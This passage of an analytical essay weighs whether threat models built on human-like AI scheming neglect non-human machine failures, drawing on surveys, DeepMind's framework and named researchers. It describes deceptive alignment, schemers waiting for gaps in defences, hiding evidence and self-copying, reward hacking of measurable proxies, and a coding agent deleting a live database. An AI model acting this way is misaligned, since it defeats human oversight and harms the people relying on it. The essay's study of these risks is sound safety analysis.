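The MIT AI Risk Repository covers a much wider range of documents. Its creators, Slattery and colleagues, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the definitions, which give a rough idea of what the people who write such frameworks have already thought of:

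| Failure | Closest category | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | AI pursuing its own goals | Named in substance: deception used to seek power |
| Reward hacking | AI pursuing its own goals | Named as a source of misaligned behaviour |
| Adversarial examples | AI security vulnerabilities and attacks | General: manipulation that causes unsafe outputs |
| Distribution shift | Lack of capability or robustness | General: unreliable performance under varying conditions |
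| Sycophancy loops | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of consensus reality | Partial: too much trust in AI, and misinformation that matches a person's beliefs |
| Shared errors | Multi-agent risks | Partial: failures that spread between systems |
| Model collapse | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Slight: culture becoming more uniform |

These placements involve some judgement, because the categories describe kinds of harm more than technical causes. A broad category can be enough. For example, a threat model for a hospital system needs to cover wrong answers about a drug, but it doesn't need a separate entry for those caused by a glitch token.

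Shared errors are the clearest gap. None of the 24 definitions describes many separate copies failing in the same way. The definition of multi-agent risks covers systems that affect one another through conflict, collusion or cascading failures. It partly fits the stalled taxis that blocked one another in San Francisco. But the Waymo cars with the school-bus defect didn't need to interact to have the same fault, and neither do language models from different companies that give the same wrong answer.

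Sycophancy loops are a smaller gap. The existing categories cover users who trust a chatbot too much and chatbots that supply agreeable falsehoods, but not how the trust and the falsehoods can reinforce each other over hundreds of messages.

The website for MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shortens the risk definitions and leaves out some of the less human causes. The full definition of AI pursuing its own goals includes reward hacking, and the full definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from a failure in the AI system. The short versions omit these causes but keep deception in both definitions and power-seeking in the first. Someone who read only the website could picture the risks as more like human misbehavior than the experts did when they rated them.

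### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the 24 categories in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

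For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, the average estimate for a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

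In the study, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide breakdown of trust in information would count as a catastrophe, as would more than a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so a software fault that cost businesses $100 billion would be catastrophic even if it injured nobody. An ordinary machine failure could therefore qualify more easily than if only deaths counted.

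The estimates also cannot be combined into a total. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But one disaster could count under several risk categories. If every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest estimate, the total probability would be only that category's 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

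The experts may have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated risks in the areas they had chosen to study. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Forecasting tournaments that used a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Because the thresholds differ, it is impossible to say how much of the gap between these estimates and the experts' comes from pessimism.

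### Rogue goals, unreliable systems and interacting systems

If experts shared the assumptions of human-style threat models, they should consider AI with its own goals far more dangerous than AI that is merely unreliable. The published figures do not show this clearly:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
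| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | at least 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Multi-agent risks | at least 5% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges in the last two rows follow from the overall results. With safeguards, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and only five stayed above 10%. Lack of robustness and multi-agent risks were not among those five. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals with safeguards was therefore at most about 4 percentage points higher than the estimate for either risk, and may have been slightly lower.

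A difference of that size would mean little. For competitive dynamics, a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems, the 95% confidence interval without new safeguards ran from 12.0% to 21.6%. Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 5% and one says 50%, the average is 9.5%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found particularly strong disagreement about misalignment, their term for AI pursuing its own goals, because there are no past cases to estimate a rate from.

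The category with the highest estimate is also difficult to interpret. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or system failure. The category would therefore include an AI that controls laboratory equipment and makes a dangerous virus because it misreads an instruction, even though neither the AI nor any person intended harm. The survey did not ask experts to divide the 21.5% among the three causes, so we can't tell how much of it reflects concern about malfunction.

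In their written comments, some experts took an equally broad view of AI pursuing its own goals. One cited a programming agent that deleted a table from a company's live database while trying to complete a task. The expert counted this as pursuing a goal because the agent was following a step in its own plan, and imagined the same thing happening to a national database of airline passengers. This is much closer to the loss of Yue's emails than to scheming. Another expert expected many narrow systems with small misalignments instead of one superintelligence. Others doubted that AI could have goals at all. Because the experts had such different ideas in mind, the average of their answers cannot show how likely they thought scheming was.

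Elsewhere in the survey, some experts mentioned failures that the definitions leave out, though the survey didn't ask them to rate these failures separately. Commenting on competitive dynamics, one expert gave "correlated AI agents sparking a financial meltdown" as an example of an acute catastrophe, which comes close to describing shared errors. Another blamed competition for chatbots that tell users whatever will keep them talking, and cited a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

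Two further results count against the idea that experts mostly fear a human-like wrongdoer. False or misleading information, defined as something AI systems produce inadvertently, had the fifth-highest average severity and an estimated 12.8% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, although specialists had ranked it only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. The scale was based on deaths, money and institutions, so it may not suit a harm that builds up through millions of private conversations.

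The survey measured respondents' concern but did not cover which safeguards work or which failures developers test for before a release. A company may test thoroughly for a failure that has no category of its own, or list a risk prominently and never measure it. To find out what a company tests for, someone would have to check its safety framework and risk reports for specific tests and thresholds.

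### Mistakes and misalignment at Google DeepMind

Some threat models mention machine error but explain why they give it less attention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, April 2025) divides the risks from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Under this division, a misaligned system does something it knows its developers did not intend, while a system that makes a mistake causes harm without realising it. The paper's example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

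The researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Their threat model also includes mistakes, but they leave these to ordinary safety engineering, such as testing. They expect it to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and they note that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely in most fields.

Many of the failures above would count as mistakes under this definition. The sepsis model did not represent the fact that it was detecting doctors' suspicions, and the Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes did not represent doing so as wrong. Other failures are harder to classify, such as a chatbot that learned to agree with its users. Its flattery would be misalignment if the model represents the fact that its developers wanted honest answers, and a mistake if it does not. A developer who used this division to assign work would first have to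 find out what the model represents.

The argument for paying less attention to mistakes also depends on whether safeguards against human mistakes work on AI mistakes, and that question is central to the dispute over catastrophic risk.

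## Arguments about whether these failures could cause a catastrophe

Google DeepMind leaves AI mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to explain how a strange machine error could get past ordinary safeguards and then cause a catastrophe.

### The argument for neglect

The claim that human-style threat models miss a route to catastrophe rests on four premises:

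1. Capable systems still fail in ways that people do not.
2. Organisations give these systems critical roles, in which a wrong output can kill many people or disable something that many people depend on.
3. Many copies fail together, or one system acts faster than people can correct it.
4. The safeguards around the system assume human patterns of error and therefore miss the failure.

If all four premises hold for the same system, it could cause a catastrophe without deceiving anyone or seeking power, and people using a threat model based on human misbehavior would have no reason to test for the failure. Evidence for each premise from a different system does not show that all four hold together. For example, the evidence on glitch tokens comes from language models, while some of the best evidence on critical roles comes from hospital software.

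The best-supported claim is that strange failures persist. Recent models still have glitch tokens and flatter their users. But these failures may become less frequent as models improve. Steinhardt (2022), in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, noted that larger models had so far become less brittle in unfamiliar conditions. Improving new models does not fix old ones, however. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that organisations could still be using models from 2020 decades later, just as airlines and stock exchanges still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

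There is less evidence that organisations will give AI critical roles. Arnold and Toner wrote that organisations had mostly used AI where little was at stake, such as ranking news and targeting adverts, but they expected its use to spread to power plants, hospitals and weapons. Hundreds of hospitals have since used Epic's sepsis model, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. A single fault in either could not plausibly kill a million people. The premise also depends on what organisations choose, so a government could make it false for nuclear weapons by keeping AI out of launch decisions.

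Waymo's recalls and Baidu's stopped taxis leave little doubt that copies can fail together. The harm was limited partly because a taxi can usually stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Speed can be dangerous even with a single copy. In one of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical cases, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the data show far too much electricity on the grid. Within seconds, a utility's software shuts down several power plants and blacks out a region.

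Whether safeguards miss these failures depends on the safeguard. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether a tired operator or a faulty program caused the build-up. A second opinion protects much less if both opinions come from models that share errors. Testing is also harder than it was for older automated systems, which engineers could often test exhaustively or analyse mathematically. A modern model has too many possible inputs, so companies check a sample of its decisions. Suppose they check 10,000 and find no failures. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce such a clean result about 5% of the time, since

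(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail 300 times a day.

### A false missile warning

The most serious of Arnold and Toner's cases concerns an imaginary American missile defence system that can launch interceptors by itself. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. The system classifies the glare as a series of missile launches and fires its interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders order a retaliatory strike because they believe they are under attack.

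The case resembles a real incident in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

For the imaginary case to end in catastrophe, all of the following must happen:

1. A glare appears that is unlike anything in the system's training data.
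2. The system classifies it as missile launches with high confidence.
3. No other sensor contradicts the warning in time, or the system fires without waiting for one.
4. The system has authority to fire alone, or the person in charge approves without enough doubt.
5. The Chinese side mistakes the interceptors for an attack.
6. American officials fail to explain the mistake in time.
7. Chinese commanders order a strike instead of waiting.
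8. The strike, or the American response to it, kills people on a catastrophic scale.

If the glare has appeared and each of the other seven conditions has an independent 10% chance, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million. At 50% each, it is 1 in 128. Nobody knows the right numbers, and the conditions are unlikely to be independent. During a political crisis, officers on both sides would have less time and more reason to expect an attack, which would make several of the later conditions more likely.

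Machine error satisfies the second condition. It could also satisfy the third and fifth if the other sensors, or the Chinese radar, relied on models with the same weakness. The other conditions depend mainly on human decisions. Tests for deception would not reveal the danger, but an engineer with no theory of non-human error could still stop the sequence by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor and a decision from someone in Petrov's position. The case is therefore better evidence that a machine error could start a catastrophe than that safety engineers have overlooked the danger.

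Many shared faults would do far less damage. In another of Arnold and Toner's cases, an update makes a fleet of driverless taxis brake when they detect a face near the windscreen. The taxis then brake for a singer's face in adverts on city buses, causing thousands of collisions across the country. The system has a non-human weakness, a critical role and many identical copies, yet the harm would probably fall well short of a million deaths.

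### Why a schemer may be harder to stop

The main reply to the argument for neglect is that an accident does not look for gaps in a defence, while a schemer does. Suppose a system's defences are down 0.1% of the time. A fault that strikes at random moments will strike 999 times on average while the defences are working before it strikes while they are down. Each harmless occurrence gives engineers a chance to find and repair the fault. If they need 100 occurrences to do so, the chance that at least one has coincided with the gap is

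1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

If they repair it after the first, the chance is 0.1%. A schemer that can recognise the gap will wait for it, so its first visible misdeed may be the disastrous one.

Accidents are also easier to recover from. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because the model did nothing to resist. A scheming model might hide the evidence, copy itself elsewhere or behave well until the investigation ended. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano considers the key difference between an ordinary accident and a disaster caused by influence-seeking AI systems to be what remains afterwards. People can rebuild after an accident, but after such a disaster, powerful systems would still be seeking influence and would oppose them.

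Scheming has disadvantages of its own, which weakens the reply somewhat. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that a schemer must keep checking whether it has a real opportunity, while its developers may set up false ones to catch it. He compares this to planning a coup in a police state where the police constantly try to trick people into revealing such plans. Even deciding to behave well for strategic reasons takes some computation. If a model can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and the decision takes ten, then 0.1% of the steps are unavailable for improving the model's score in training. A very cautious schemer might also do so much useful safety work while waiting that its opportunity never comes.

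An accident can happen without planning, but it also lacks the advantages planning would provide. Models have overstepped limits in recent tests, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes experimental evidence of models hiding their abilities or actions, so developers have good reason to keep threat models based on human misbehavior.

### Faults that escape early correction

The reply depends on a fault causing small accidents before it causes a large one. A fault shared by many copies of a model may instead cause serious harm the first time it appears, which would give engineers no earlier warning. For example, if 3,000 copies fail at the same moment, and each independently has a 0.1% chance that its safeguards are not working, the chance that at least one copy fails without working safeguards is about 95%.

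A date can trigger such a fault everywhere at once. Arnold and Toner imagine software that directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with free beds. It works well through November and December, but on 1 January it starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice the strange pattern but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well. People can therefore notice a failure and not correct it, especially after a long run of success.

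Small accidents are also a poor guide to a danger that rises suddenly. Steinhardt cites Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium built in layers. With 56 layers it would have done nothing, but with 57 and no control rods it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and measurement, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a tolerable fault will become a disaster.

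Christiano describes how such a threshold could arise as societies automate more of their work. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into unfamiliar conditions. Their failures disturb other systems, which then fail too. He adds that this could be harder to prevent if developers promptly fix every small failure, because there may never be a medium-sized one that persuades governments to reduce their dependence on automation. In his account, influence-seeking AI systems take advantage of the collapse, but distribution shift alone could start it.

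An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, while an accident involves no such search. In one of Arnold and Toner's cases, insurgents steal the code of an image recognition system that helps an air force choose targets. They find patterns that make the system label a vehicle as an enemy and paint them on parked school buses. They paint their own vehicles with other patterns that make the system label them as harmless. Analysts under pressure then order strikes on the buses. The programs that exposed KataGo's weakness were likewise trained specifically to beat it.

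Catastrophe is more plausible if attackers exploit these failures, but the claim is then about harm that a person intends, and developers' threat models already include misuse by people. Developers could still miss the particular weakness, because a pattern that fools the system may look like meaningless paint to the people who test it.

Slow harms that look like success are a harder problem, because there may be no accident to notice. Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than those they can't. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. Preventing 100 burglaries lowers the reported number from 500 to 450. Making reporting so difficult that only 40% of victims do it lowers the reported number to 400 without preventing any burglaries. A system that tries many policies and keeps whichever lowers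 the reported number most would choose the second.

This is reward hacking on the scale of a public institution. Officials can correct it as long as they understand what the system is doing. Christiano expects such systems to eventually become too complex for people to correct unaided. Officials would then use AI to correct them and judge the results by another measurable proxy. People might grow richer on paper while losing influence over where their society is going, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

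Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this halfway state would not last. People whose AI systems mostly did what they wanted would use them to reverse the damage. If people had lost the power to reverse it, AI systems would soon take complete control, including of the armed forces. Christiano accepted that a takeover would probably follow quickly. He also thought that developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, and that the main reason to fear an AI killing everyone was that it might develop goals its developers never specified. On his view, then, bad proxies alone could cause people to lose control of their future, but mass death would probably require a failure more like human misbehavior.

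*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, credits John Wentworth with describing a more specific route. Developers ask an early advanced AI how to make its more powerful successors safe. It produces plausible but wrong research, which the developers cannot check properly, and they build the successors anyway. The early AI doesn't need to scheme, since training that rewards convincing answers could be enough to cause this. Its mundane error becomes catastrophic only if the successor is dangerous, so this route also depends on a possible takeover by the second system.

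### Whether safety techniques fail together

Many developers hope to reduce the danger by combining several imperfect safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on independence. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and always fail together, the chance of total failure is 10%. Even a small overlap makes total failure much more likely than it would be if the safeguards failed independently. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of total failure is about 1%.

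Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or building safe AI against seven conditions that might defeat them:

| Condition | Techniques it would probably defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training carries over dangerously to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models begin deceiving their developers early in training | 4 | 0 |
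| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The counts follow the paper's summary table. The paper's discussion is more pessimistic than the table about iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the result. Dung and Mai suggest in the discussion that deception and collusion could defeat it too.

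The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one have five in common. A better combination would be debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which developers adjust the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty. Under every condition in the table except the first, at least one of these two would probably still work. Both could fail if safe behaviour does not carry over to new situations.

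Only early deception and collusion clearly resemble human wrongdoing. Poor generalisation, the most widely shared weakness, can affect an AI that has no wish to deceive anyone. This gives some support to the argument that these failures are neglected, because a developer who planned only for scheming AIs could combine several techniques that all fail under distribution shift. But the table records the two researchers' judgements rather than experimental results, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, the methods most likely to catch an accident after training.

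### From strange drives to a takeover

People who expect AI to fail in strange ways may also expect it to fail deliberately. Steinhardt devotes most of his essay to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. For example, a model might gain one point each time it pursues its own goal. If it does so during training, training soon changes it, and it gains only a few points. If it does what its developers reward until training ends, it can then pursue its own goal 1,000 times and gain 1,000 points.

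Steinhardt doubts that events will follow this story exactly. He sees no clear reason why a model would come to maximise one fixed reward, and he says that complicated stories about the future are nearly always wrong. He expects something similar that differs in many details, perhaps involving "drives" like human hunger or curiosity. He also thinks that other strange failures receive too little attention, including Christiano's slow loss of control. To study that failure, he suggests measuring how much more easily models fool people who have five seconds to think than people who have two minutes or half an hour.

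*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, connects strange failures to a takeover more directly. It argues that training gives AI systems a mix of alien drives that only happen to produce helpful behaviour under normal conditions, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would seize control and reshape the world to suit them. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that people would tend to die as a side effect, because the AI would not care about them and would use the world's resources for its own ends.

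On the book's website, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists sycophancy, chatbot-related delusions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as evidence of such drives, and refers readers to the book's discussion of "SolidGoldMagikarp". Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a chatbot can explain why feeding a delusion is harmful and then feed one anyway. They treat the cases as signs that AI systems pursue ends nobody intended, and say in *AI-Induced Psychosis* that their concern is not that today's small social harms will grow into larger ones.

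Drives explain some of these failures better than others. Sycophancy is at least a stable tendency that training can strengthen. A glitch token produces strange output because training barely adjusted its embedding, which doesn't involve a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that a chatbot deep in a long conversation may lose access to what it could explain in a short one. Even if they are right about the drives, their path to catastrophe still depends on an AI that seeks power. Their argument therefore gives developers a reason to study strange failures, but not to drop threat models based on human misbehavior.

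Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), replies that alien motivations can be safe if the AI reliably rejects rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. An AI that follows instructions has more room for error than one that reshapes the whole future according to its own values, which would need to be almost perfect. Carlsmith compares an AI that rejects rogue actions to a person with a firm rule against lying, who refuses to lie even if refusing will lead to five lies later. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power might refuse for reasons no person would share, and the refusal would still protect people.

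He also argues that if bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is hard, good behaviour there should be evidence that it is easier. In his view, most of the worrying behaviour seen so far served goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task. He compares a safe AI with alien motivations to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for ordinary use despite being vulnerable to adversarial examples.

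That comparison also shows where his argument is vulnerable. Ordinary classifiers do well on unaltered images and fail almost completely when an attack program searches for their mistakes. An AI that pursues a difficult goal also searches through many possible plans, and it may find one that is dangerous but that its rules do not quite forbid. Carlsmith recognises this problem, and adds that people will find it harder to predict how alien motivations apply in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AI that is smarter than people. (When he wrote the essay, he was about to join Anthropic, but he said that he was speaking only for himself.)

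### Useful systems and weak institutions

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to assuming that an advanced AI will behave like an animal. In *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, he argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants. He says AI developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model doesn't need to preserve itself to do well. He thinks domestic animals are a closer comparison, because people bred them to be useful and pleasant.

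Because of this comparison, Drexler worries most about systems that damage people's judgement, abilities and independence by becoming very good at pleasing them. Sycophantic chatbots fit this description well. He thinks the animal comparison leads researchers to focus their safety work on the wrong problems, which makes him one of the clearest supporters of the claim that these failures are neglected. He does not deny that AI can pursue goals, and he warns that models trained on human writing can imitate people's desire for power and survival.

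Drexler proposes to avoid creating a powerful independent agent by dividing up large tasks. Some AI systems would draw up plans, people would choose among the plans, and other AI systems would carry out limited parts and check the results. He says that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous, while he needs to show only that some safe designs exist. But the existence of safe designs is not enough, because a safe design protects people only if developers use it, and a single careless developer could build something else.

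*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories of AI takeover feature a brilliant AI because they assume people will defend themselves fairly well, and that a moderately capable AI may be enough if institutions are weak enough. One of its examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a reward. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the reversed reward trained the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and discovered the mistake only when training had finished.

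In the essay's disaster scenarios, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters, a company rejects a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs, or people openly help a misaligned AI develop a virus. Some of these AI systems have plainly harmful goals, so the scenarios do not depend on failures that have no human counterpart. But they weaken the main reply to the argument for neglect, because that reply assumes that people who notice a warning will act on it.

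One commenter on the essay objects that a disaster large enough to kill everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. AI research depends on working chip factories, software and laboratories, and a badly managed AI might wreck these before it could do anything worse. The commenter imagines an internet so full of scams, faulty code and worthless research that people go back to paper and largely stop making chips. Humanity would survive, but the losses would almost certainly exceed $100 billion, the MIT survey's threshold for a catastrophe.
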